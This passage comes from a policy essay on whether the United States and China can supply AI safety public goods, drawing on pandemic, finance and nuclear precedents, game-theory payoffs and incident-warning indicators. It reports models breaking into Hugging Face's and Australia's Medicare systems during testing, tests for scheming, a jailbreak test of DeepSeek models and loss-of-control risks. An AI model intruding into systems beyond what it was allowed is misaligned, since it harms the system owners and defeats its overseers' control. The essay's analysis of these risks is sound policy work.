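Governments had more success with rules. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex they had yet to negotiate, and the agreement could not open for signature without it. The agreement gives the WHO no power over national health policy, which made it easier to accept.

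Some of the best vaccine makers are American, and the agreement can't oblige them to take part, but the WHO can still make contracts with them. Under a 2011 framework for pandemic influenza, companies promise the WHO a share of their vaccines in exchange for access to samples of new flu viruses. The scientists who assess AI risk would like a similar contract with frontier developers, but they have nothing as valuable to offer.

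In *China and the shifting nature of global health governance*, Youde (2026) recalls that cooperation on health was widely seen as firmly entrenched before 2020. The system has survived the loss of its largest donor, but with fewer staff and less money. This is a milder outcome than Kindleberger's depression, but the smaller WHO has not yet faced another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19.

### The dollars that only one bank could create

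Before 2008, European banks had bought large amounts of American mortgage debt with dollars borrowed for a few days or weeks at a time. When Lehman Brothers failed, the lenders stopped renewing these loans. The European Central Bank could create as many euros as its banks wanted, but it could not create the dollars they owed.

The Federal Reserve solved this with swap lines. It gave the European Central Bank dollars and took euros of equal value in exchange. The European Central Bank lent the dollars to eurozone banks and bore the risk that they would fail, so the Federal Reserve never had to judge whether a particular German or French bank was sound. On an agreed date, the two central banks swapped the currencies back at the original exchange rate, and the European Central Bank paid interest.

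In October 2008 the Federal Reserve removed the limit on dollar swaps for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, and offered $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Fourteen central banks eventually had swap lines. Their borrowing peaked at about $580 billion in December, and they repaid all of it.

A coalition could not have done this. The promise of unlimited dollars calmed the markets, and only the bank that creates dollars could make that promise. China alone held almost $2 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in dollars. But to lend on that scale, China and other holders would have had to sell or pledge American government bonds during a panic, and everyone would have known that the money could run out. East Asian governments had a network of swap agreements with one another, but none drew on it, and South Korea turned to the Federal Reserve.

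Others cannot replace a supplier of something they can't make or buy. When the United States withdrew from the WHO, the organization mostly lost money, which other donors can provide. A coalition can also pay for a secretariat, a testing institute or safety research on AI, but it cannot buy the results of secret tests on an unreleased American model or order a Chinese laboratory to stop training a model. These are closer to the dollars needed in the 2008 crisis, which only the Federal Reserve could create. Unlike that monopoly, however, the one on test results weakens as other developers' models reach the same abilities.

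A leader can also leave some countries without help. In the finance case, the Federal Reserve chose who got a swap line, and other governments that asked for one did not get it.

### Middle powers and their limits

Brookings hopes that middle and small powers, which gain the most from agreed rules, can become a stabilising "third pole" between the United States and China. There is some reason to think this is possible, because these powers make up most of the network that runs joint tests of AI models.

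Their record in 2025 was discouraging, though. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) found that the G7's statement on AI that year did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had written a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and self-replicating models. Even that code drew heavily on promises that American companies had already made at the Biden White House, according to Ben Buchanan, who advised it on AI.

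Kraus cites Trump's return as a major reason for the change, partly because governments already arguing with him about tariffs and Ukraine were reluctant to add AI. But France had turned against strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. It had a promising AI company, Mistral, and one of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. A middle power with an AI industry is tempted to protect its companies from strict rules, as a great power is, but on a smaller scale.

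Kraus also lists work that continued, such as a first AI dialogue between Britain and China and an agreement between the British and Canadian safety institutes. In August 2025 he considered such work increasingly exceptional. The second International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel have since made that judgement seem slightly too pessimistic about research, but no coalition has produced a new binding rule that applies to both American and Chinese developers.

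Middle powers have one strong source of leverage, the supply of advanced chips, but it would be hard to use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could sell only to developers that accept common safety rules. But the Netherlands already keeps ASML's best machines from China, largely at Washington's request, so it has less left to threaten Beijing with. Using this leverage against American companies would mean defying the country that Taiwan and Japan rely on for their defence. It would also be technically difficult, because ASML makes an essential part of its machines in California.

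### Can rivalry renew the institutions?

In *International Institutions, Institutional Balancing, and Peaceful Order Transition* (2020), the political scientists Kai He and Huiyun Feng argue that worry about the Kindleberger trap is unwarranted, because order doesn't need a leader, or even much goodwill between the great powers. They argue that great powers now compete through institutions, which they call institutional balancing. A state can try to constrain a rival through the rules of a shared institution, or build a new one that excludes it. Either way, the state has to invest in institutions, and existing ones have to change to stay relevant. This competition could produce a steady supply of public goods even if no state acts out of generosity.

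The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Nye counted in China's favour, lends some support to this. In May 2015, less than two months after the deadline for joining the bank as a founder, Japan announced $110 billion for infrastructure in Asia. Countries that needed roads and power stations then had both China and Japan competing to finance them.

Something similar is happening in AI. China offers training and technology through its World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States has gathered its partners in Pax Silica. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a third body. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that this forum would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow its rules. The forum would provide a club good, because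 only those that met its safety requirements would have access.

Competition between such clubs could easily weaken their conditions for joining. Suppose a country values access to the best American models at 10, and Chinese open models that come without conditions at 8. It will join the American club only if the burden of following the rules is less than 2. Without the Chinese alternative, it would accept a burden of up to 10. These numbers are invented, but any useful alternative would reduce the burden a country will accept. Rivalry leads each side to offer more of what potential members want. Most want access, and few are asking for stricter limits on what they may do.

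The argument by Kai He and Huiyun Feng works better for roads and training places than for restraint. It deserves more credit on one aspect of safety, though, because each power has a motive to find and publish faults in the other's models. When the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it reported that a common jailbreak got the most secure of them to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The centre had an obvious interest in that result, but the tests were useful to anyone choosing a model, including people outside both countries. Chinese testers have the same incentive to look for faults in American models. Neither side has much reason to publish faults in its own models, so this kind of rivalry works best for models that outsiders can already use.

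### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke, as did Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic named two main dangers: terrorists could use AI to build biological weapons, and models could become too capable for their developers to control. Roytburg reports that he proposed to governments a ban on AI-made biological weapons, then verification, then a global alert system.

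Governments would give up little by agreeing to the ban, because they have mostly accepted it already. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means, and the United States, China and Pakistan all belong to it. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining. The ban would therefore change little without verification, which is the step Washington and Beijing find hardest.

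Altman, who wanted incident reports shared quickly, told the Council that decisions about AI should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio went further than either executive and called for licensing frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Under licensing, developers need official permission before they go ahead.

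The two governments that would have to agree largely repeated their earlier positions. The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Pakistan's reply focused on access. *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), from Geo News, reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, backed China's initiative and warned against using safety to deny countries technology. He also wanted human control over AI and worried about misinformation and cyberattacks. Other developing countries also objected to being left out. A week later, Reuters reported that they were calling for a larger role in writing the rules, in *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), carried by Dunya News.

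In reply, Delangue told the Council that control of powerful AI by a few companies and countries was a greater risk than the AI itself. He had a commercial interest in the answer, as did the executives there from Anthropic and OpenAI, which make their money from closed models.

Both objections have more force against some proposals than others. A ban on biological weapons takes nothing from Pakistan that it wants, and a global alert system would give it warnings it can't get now. Licensing could harm countries that depend on open models, because if only a few rich companies could get a licence, everyone else would have to buy from them. A government that wants wide support for safety rules would do well to propose an alert system before licensing.

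### What companies can supply by themselves

Frontier developers have much of the knowledge that the assessments lack, so they can supply some public goods by publishing it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, and Altman said the company was sharing what it had learned so far, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Anthropic later disclosed four cases of its own. In one respect these announcements were more useful to the world than the US–China incident channel will be, because anyone in Kenya or Beijing could read them the same day.

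Companies can share methods in the same way. OpenAI publishes findings from outside testers, including Apollo Research's tests for scheming, according to its answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary questionnaire based on the G7's code of conduct. OpenAI also answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those shared by other organisations, to identify risks, but it did not describe what the reports contain.

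This is typical of what companies supply voluntarily. The company decides what to disclose, when, and to whom. It can also stop disclosing, perhaps because a new chief executive or its lawyers disagree with the practice.

Companies can restrain themselves more easily than they can bind others. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down before and would again. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The leading American companies could agree to pause together, but that might break competition law unless the government allowed it, and a Chinese developer outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. A company also cannot give inspectors access to another company's laboratory or stop an army from using a model in a way that its developer thinks reckless.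 Governments can even restrict a company's warnings by classifying a discovery and forbidding the company to discuss it abroad.

The companies do not dispute that a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. Two weeks before the Council met, OpenAI wrote that AI systems that speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments", and urged Congress to mandate testing, independent assessments and incident reports. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandatory rules might suit two large companies that can afford to comply, and would make it easier for them to justify caution to shareholders. Those motives are a reason to look closely at the details of the rules they propose, but they don't make voluntary promises binding on other companies.

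Nuclear power shows how much operators can achieve by working together. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, which sends teams of foreign engineers to review plants in almost every country with nuclear power. This is probably the best precedent for cooperation between American and Chinese AI companies, since it crossed a worse political divide than the present one.

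However, a nuclear plant in Ukraine does not compete for customers with one in Pennsylvania, so an operator loses no business by teaching a foreign one to run its reactor safely. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, and teaching a rival about safety might also improve its product. American utilities also knew that a regulator could shut down a plant that ignored other utilities' advice. Frontier AI developers in the United States face no similar federal threat. They could still copy part of the arrangement by exchanging reports on accidents and failed tests, which reveal less about how to build a better model.

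### Which goods need both powers

The three AI goods differ in how much of them depends on something that only Washington or Beijing controls.

Others can supply a scientific assessment, and already do. American companies hold most of the missing evidence and could provide it even if their government did not take part. The assessment would have gaps wherever Washington kept a discovery secret, but so would one that Washington paid for.

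Others can supply incident warnings in part. Companies can announce accidents, and a group of countries could set up an office to pass warnings to everyone who needs them. A third country could carry messages between the two powers. Switzerland has done this for the United States and Iran since 1980, and passed messages between them in January 2020, when they were close to war. But an intermediary can't make the Chinese government answer a message or make the American government admit that an intrusion came from its own laboratory.

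Safety rules that cover all frontier developers need the support of both the United States and China. Middle powers can write good tests, and European and Californian law already binds most of the American companies. But no one outside China can compel a Chinese laboratory to run those tests on a model it uses only in China, and the US federal government can override Californian law.

| Good | What others can supply | What they cannot supply | Result |
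|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Writers, money and a secretariat; evidence from companies that volunteer it | Discoveries that a government keeps secret | Others can supply it, with gaps |
| Incident warning | Public disclosures; a relay to other countries; a go-between | An official admission or reply from either power | Others can supply part of it |
| Safety rules | Shared tests; laws for companies that sell in their markets | A limit that every American and Chinese frontier developer must obey | Needs both powers |

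The objection is therefore strongest for the assessment. Of the three, the assessment is also the cheapest to provide and the least able to stop a dangerous model by itself. A coalition that wanted to do more could begin with the relay for warnings, since the coalition needs no permission from Washington or Beijing to open an office, agree on a reporting form and invite companies to use it.

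## How to tell whether the trap is closing or being escaped

Governments neglect public goods for several reasons, so the fact that the United States and China leave much AI safety work undone doesn't by itself show that they are in the Kindleberger trap. The remedy depends on the reason. If each power is waiting for the other to contribute, an agreement that makes each contribution depend on the other should help. It would do little to change the behavior of a government that sincerely thinks the danger is small.

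### Other reasons to hold back

A free rider avoids contributing even when it would cost little money and, except with all-or-nothing goods, tends to contribute less when others contribute more. China's treatment of the UN's scientific panel fits this description fairly well, since China voted for the members but is not among the donors. American conduct fits badly, because a free rider has no reason to vote against a panel that other countries are paying for. The United States must have had some other motive as well.

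In a race, each government fears that safety measures will weaken its lead. It should therefore resist anything that slows its developers or exposes their methods, but agree fairly readily to contributions that don't affect its lead. American policy in November 2026 looked much like this. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still discussed AI three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The September talks on incident alerts also did not cover chip controls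 (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

A race does not explain why Washington declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, since its support would not have hurt American developers. But Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that talk of a race makes sharing information politically sensitive and makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. An official might then refuse even a harmless contribution for fear of looking weak. Quiet technical work, such as agreeing on how to score a test, is therefore a better check on the race explanation than a joint declaration.

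If the two governments sincerely disagree about the risk, their policies should change with new evidence and hardly at all with what the rival does. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Speeches prove little, though, because officials who want to avoid a burden have a reason to call the danger exaggerated. The steps a government takes to protect itself are better evidence. In early December the National Security Agency told sensitive American networks to speed up their change of encryption, and the June executive order on frontier models is mostly about hacking too. Washington leaves loss of control largely to companies' voluntary promises. A government that believed in the danger of hacking but doubted the danger of losing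 control would behave this way. If a serious loss-of-control accident happened and American policy stayed the same, disagreement would become a much weaker explanation.

The last alternative explanation is that domestic companies have captured policy. If so, a government's reluctance should depend on which companies would have to pay, and its policy should change when the big firms change their minds, even if neither the rival country nor the evidence has changed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as driving American policy both to promote the country's AI and to restrict China's. Capture could thus make Washington more hostile to a rival as well as more lenient at home. It would also explain why the administration shelved an early draft of its June order after companies raised concerns.

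Other events don't fit the capture explanation. OpenAI has asked Congress for compulsory testing but has not got it. The November chip curbs are unlikely to have pleased Nvidia. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on terms for its military use. Capture probably explains some details of American policy better than its general direction. In China, capture is harder to detect from outside because the leading laboratories are so close to the state that it is difficult to tell who is influencing whom.

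### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence would be a mistake even for a country that won it. They use the term for AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is not how the Trump administration uses "super intelligence". The title refers to the Manhattan Project, not to Kindleberger. They grant the assumptions that advocates of a race need and examine what else follows from them.

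The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This is demanding because the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and its abilities would have to jump too suddenly for other countries to keep up or intervene. The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival.

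If both assumptions hold, a country that tries to win faces three dangers in turn:

- A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. The rival would hold off if it did not understand the danger, but then there would be nobody to race against. It would also hold off if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely at that size, or if it expected to win, which implies a race too close to leave time for safety.
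- The developers might lose control of the system. A sudden jump in ability leaves the least time to work out how to control it, and a system that can defeat any army is also a threat to the country that built it.
- Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

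Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed payoffs, read in the usual order, reverse these last two numbers, but only this version fits their text.) A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so it does better to hold back whenever *p* is above about 11 percent. With so much to gain from restraint, the two countries could rely on verification that is far from perfect.

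The numbers depend on governments wanting only security. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival gave a 90 percent chance of victory and otherwise ended in disaster, worth 0. Racing would then be the better choice for any government that valued victory at more than about 11.1, only slightly above the 10 it gets from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a purely defensive government goes ahead. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government stops, and regards the two outcomes as equally bad. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

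The best reply is that the two countries may not be running this race. If AI adds to military and economic power gradually, a country that falls behind can catch up, and neither side has to choose between attacking and surrendering. Racing is then risky but not obviously self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman themselves write that the dominant aim in American politics was to keep a general technological lead, and that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses look too similar and checking them would expose too many secrets. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

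This reply covers most of what Washington and Beijing were arguing about in 2026, such as release tests, chips and incident reports. It is less convincing the faster AI improves, because the paper assumes a sudden jump. The paper also suggests a way to recognise a race driven only by fear. A government racing for that reason should welcome a reliable way to check on its rival. One that refused would have to be seeking dominance or afraid of what the inspectors might learn.

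### Why cheap promises say little

Both governments often talk about AI safety, but they could take back most of what they say without losing anything. A statement is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would be less likely than a sincere one to make it.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is serious about warning it of accidents. Suppose also that a serious government would praise the incident channel 95 percent of the time, and an unserious one 90 percent. Hearing the praise should raise Beijing's estimate only to about 51 percent. But if a serious government would admit an embarrassing accident 60 percent of the time and an unserious one 10 percent, an admission should raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 86. Silence should lower it only to about 31 percent, because even a serious government often keeps quiet.

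The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by committing resources up front, whatever happens later, for example by hiring staff for the channel. Or it can tie its hands, so that it suffers consequences only if it breaks its word. A published rule ties a government's hands if courts, opponents or allies can point to a breach.

The promise about military AI does neither. In the interview AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower commitment. With no published text, nobody could show that either government had broken the promise, so a government that broke it would face almost no consequences.

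The sacrifice also has to be one that an insincere government would avoid. China's training places for developing countries cost money, but they may win customers for Chinese technology, so a government with no interest in safety might well offer them. Tighter chip controls are expensive for American companies, but they mainly show how seriously Washington takes the rivalry.

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it thinks is at stake. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a government needs only 11 percent confidence that the other side will show restraint to justify doing the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need 50 percent. A government that sees a race as merely expensive therefore needs far better signals than one that sees it as suicidal. Katzke and Futerman add that no realistic promise can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. When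 survival is at stake, a government needs to be able to see what the other is doing.

### Ten things to watch

The indicators below are inferences from the theory and from the record of earlier US–China agreements. For many of them, nothing has happened yet, which is less worrying than a refusal would be.

| Observation | What would count as escape | What would count as the trap closing | Reading in December 2026 |
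|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Both publish the same description of incidents they will report | Each keeps its own definition, or they drop the subject | None published |
| Tested line | Regular test messages, with prompt answers at night | The line opens but calls go unanswered | Under construction on 10 November; no known test |
| Warning at a cost to the sender | A government admits an accident in its own country before the other finds out | Each learns of the other's accidents from the press or its own spies | None known |
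| Staff and budget | A named office keeps working through new tariffs or chip curbs | One side cancels meetings in protest | AI talks survived the November chip curbs; no office or budget announced |
| Matched tests before release | Both test for the same dangers and can compare scores | Methods stay secret or incompatible | An exchange planned; no result published |
| A result that stops a release | Both bind their developers to a common limit on dangerous abilities | Each company or country sets its own limit | Six American companies owe internal standards by 31 January 2027; China's binding limits mostly cover domestic harms |
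| Checks by the other side | Each lets the other's testers examine some closed models | Both refuse, even under supervision | Americans can test Chinese open models; no known Chinese access to closed American ones |
| One assessment | Both nominate experts, help pay and accept the same report as a starting point | One supports it and the other works against it | China backs both existing assessments; the United States declined one and voted against the other's members |
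| Evidence for the assessment | Both arrange for scientists to see results from unreleased models | Scientists depend on what companies choose to publish | Mostly the latter |
| Access for third countries | A written rule passes warnings and test methods to every country affected | The two governments keep them or share them only with friends | No promise from either |

A published alert threshold need not be complicated. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria that officials apply in sequence. The first two are filters that establish, among other things, whether AI caused the incident. The paper also tests the criteria on real incidents, and it would be sensible for the two governments to do the same before they publish a definition.

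Both countries have some domestic incident-reporting rules to draw on. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since added its own requirement, so Washington could borrow a definition from it.

Calls on the existing defence telephone link have gone unanswered in the past. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the link also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An escaped model could do most of its damage in that time. Test messages sent at inconvenient times would be much better evidence that a new channel works than an opening ceremony.

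The best comparison for the row on staff and budget is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren recommend it as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They find that the two countries can sustain talks about shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week as the new chip curbs, and agreed on topics for 2027 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). But Beijing cancelled these meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not resume them until 2024, so surviving a trade dispute is a useful but not very severe test.

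The AI talks have already continued once through strained relations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to add to the strain. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they may settle the tariff truce. If that meeting goes badly and the AI dialogue still continues, that will be stronger evidence that the trap is being escaped than another friendly summit would be.

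Matched tests are more practical than they sound because so few organisations need to run them. China Focus counts about two dozen at the frontier across both countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that frustrated American trade policy. The essay proposes that the two national AI institutes define three dangers together: a model that improves itself without human approval, one that helps design weapons of mass destruction, and one that carries out cyberattacks by itself. Engineers from both countries already draft AI standards on a joint international committee. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test, so the essay's claim that no company could get around an agreed specification is too strong. Even so, the two governments would understand their disagreements much better if they measured the same thing.

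Adding up the rows would give a misleading score. A government can easily publish a threshold and never apply it, whereas a single honest warning about an embarrassing accident would be strong evidence. Some refusals are also better evidence of the cause than others. A government that won't let foreign testers near its closed models may simply be racing. Paying for an assessment or passing on a warning wouldn't give up any capability lead, so refusing to do either needs a different explanation.

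### A deal that protects only two countries

The United States and China could satisfy the first seven rows by themselves. They could run a reliable line of communication, compare tests and bind their developers while telling other governments almost nothing. Buti and Bertoldi's doubts about a "G2" apply here, since two powers can make each other safer without supplying a public good.

The objection is only partly right about safety rules. If strict rules in both countries made a global catastrophe less likely, a country with no AI industry and no part in the talks would get the same protection, even if the rules were secret, and neither power could exclude it.

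Incident warnings are different, because a country benefits only if it receives them. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a perfect warning line between the United States and China would have been of little use to Australia. If the two powers had defined an incident as damage to American or Chinese systems, their officials would have had no reason to use the line.

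Australia is a close American ally and has its own government AI testers. A poorer country outside both camps would find it harder to learn what had happened and whether the model had left anything behind. Even allies may come to know less. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that as developers kept their strongest systems private, other governments would lose the ability to judge how far the leaders had advanced.

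A two-power deal can therefore pass most of the tests and still fail on third-country access, which Nye's definition makes essential. For incident warning, that access should be a condition for saying that the powers have escaped the trap, however well the other rows turn out. It matters less for a rule that prevents a global catastrophe, provided the two powers don't write the rule to cover only their own risks. Safety tests run only in English and Mandarin, for instance, could miss dangerous failures in Swahili.

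Either power might offer outsiders access only to win friends. That motive would much less plausibly explain a written promise to warn any affected country, including the rival's partners.
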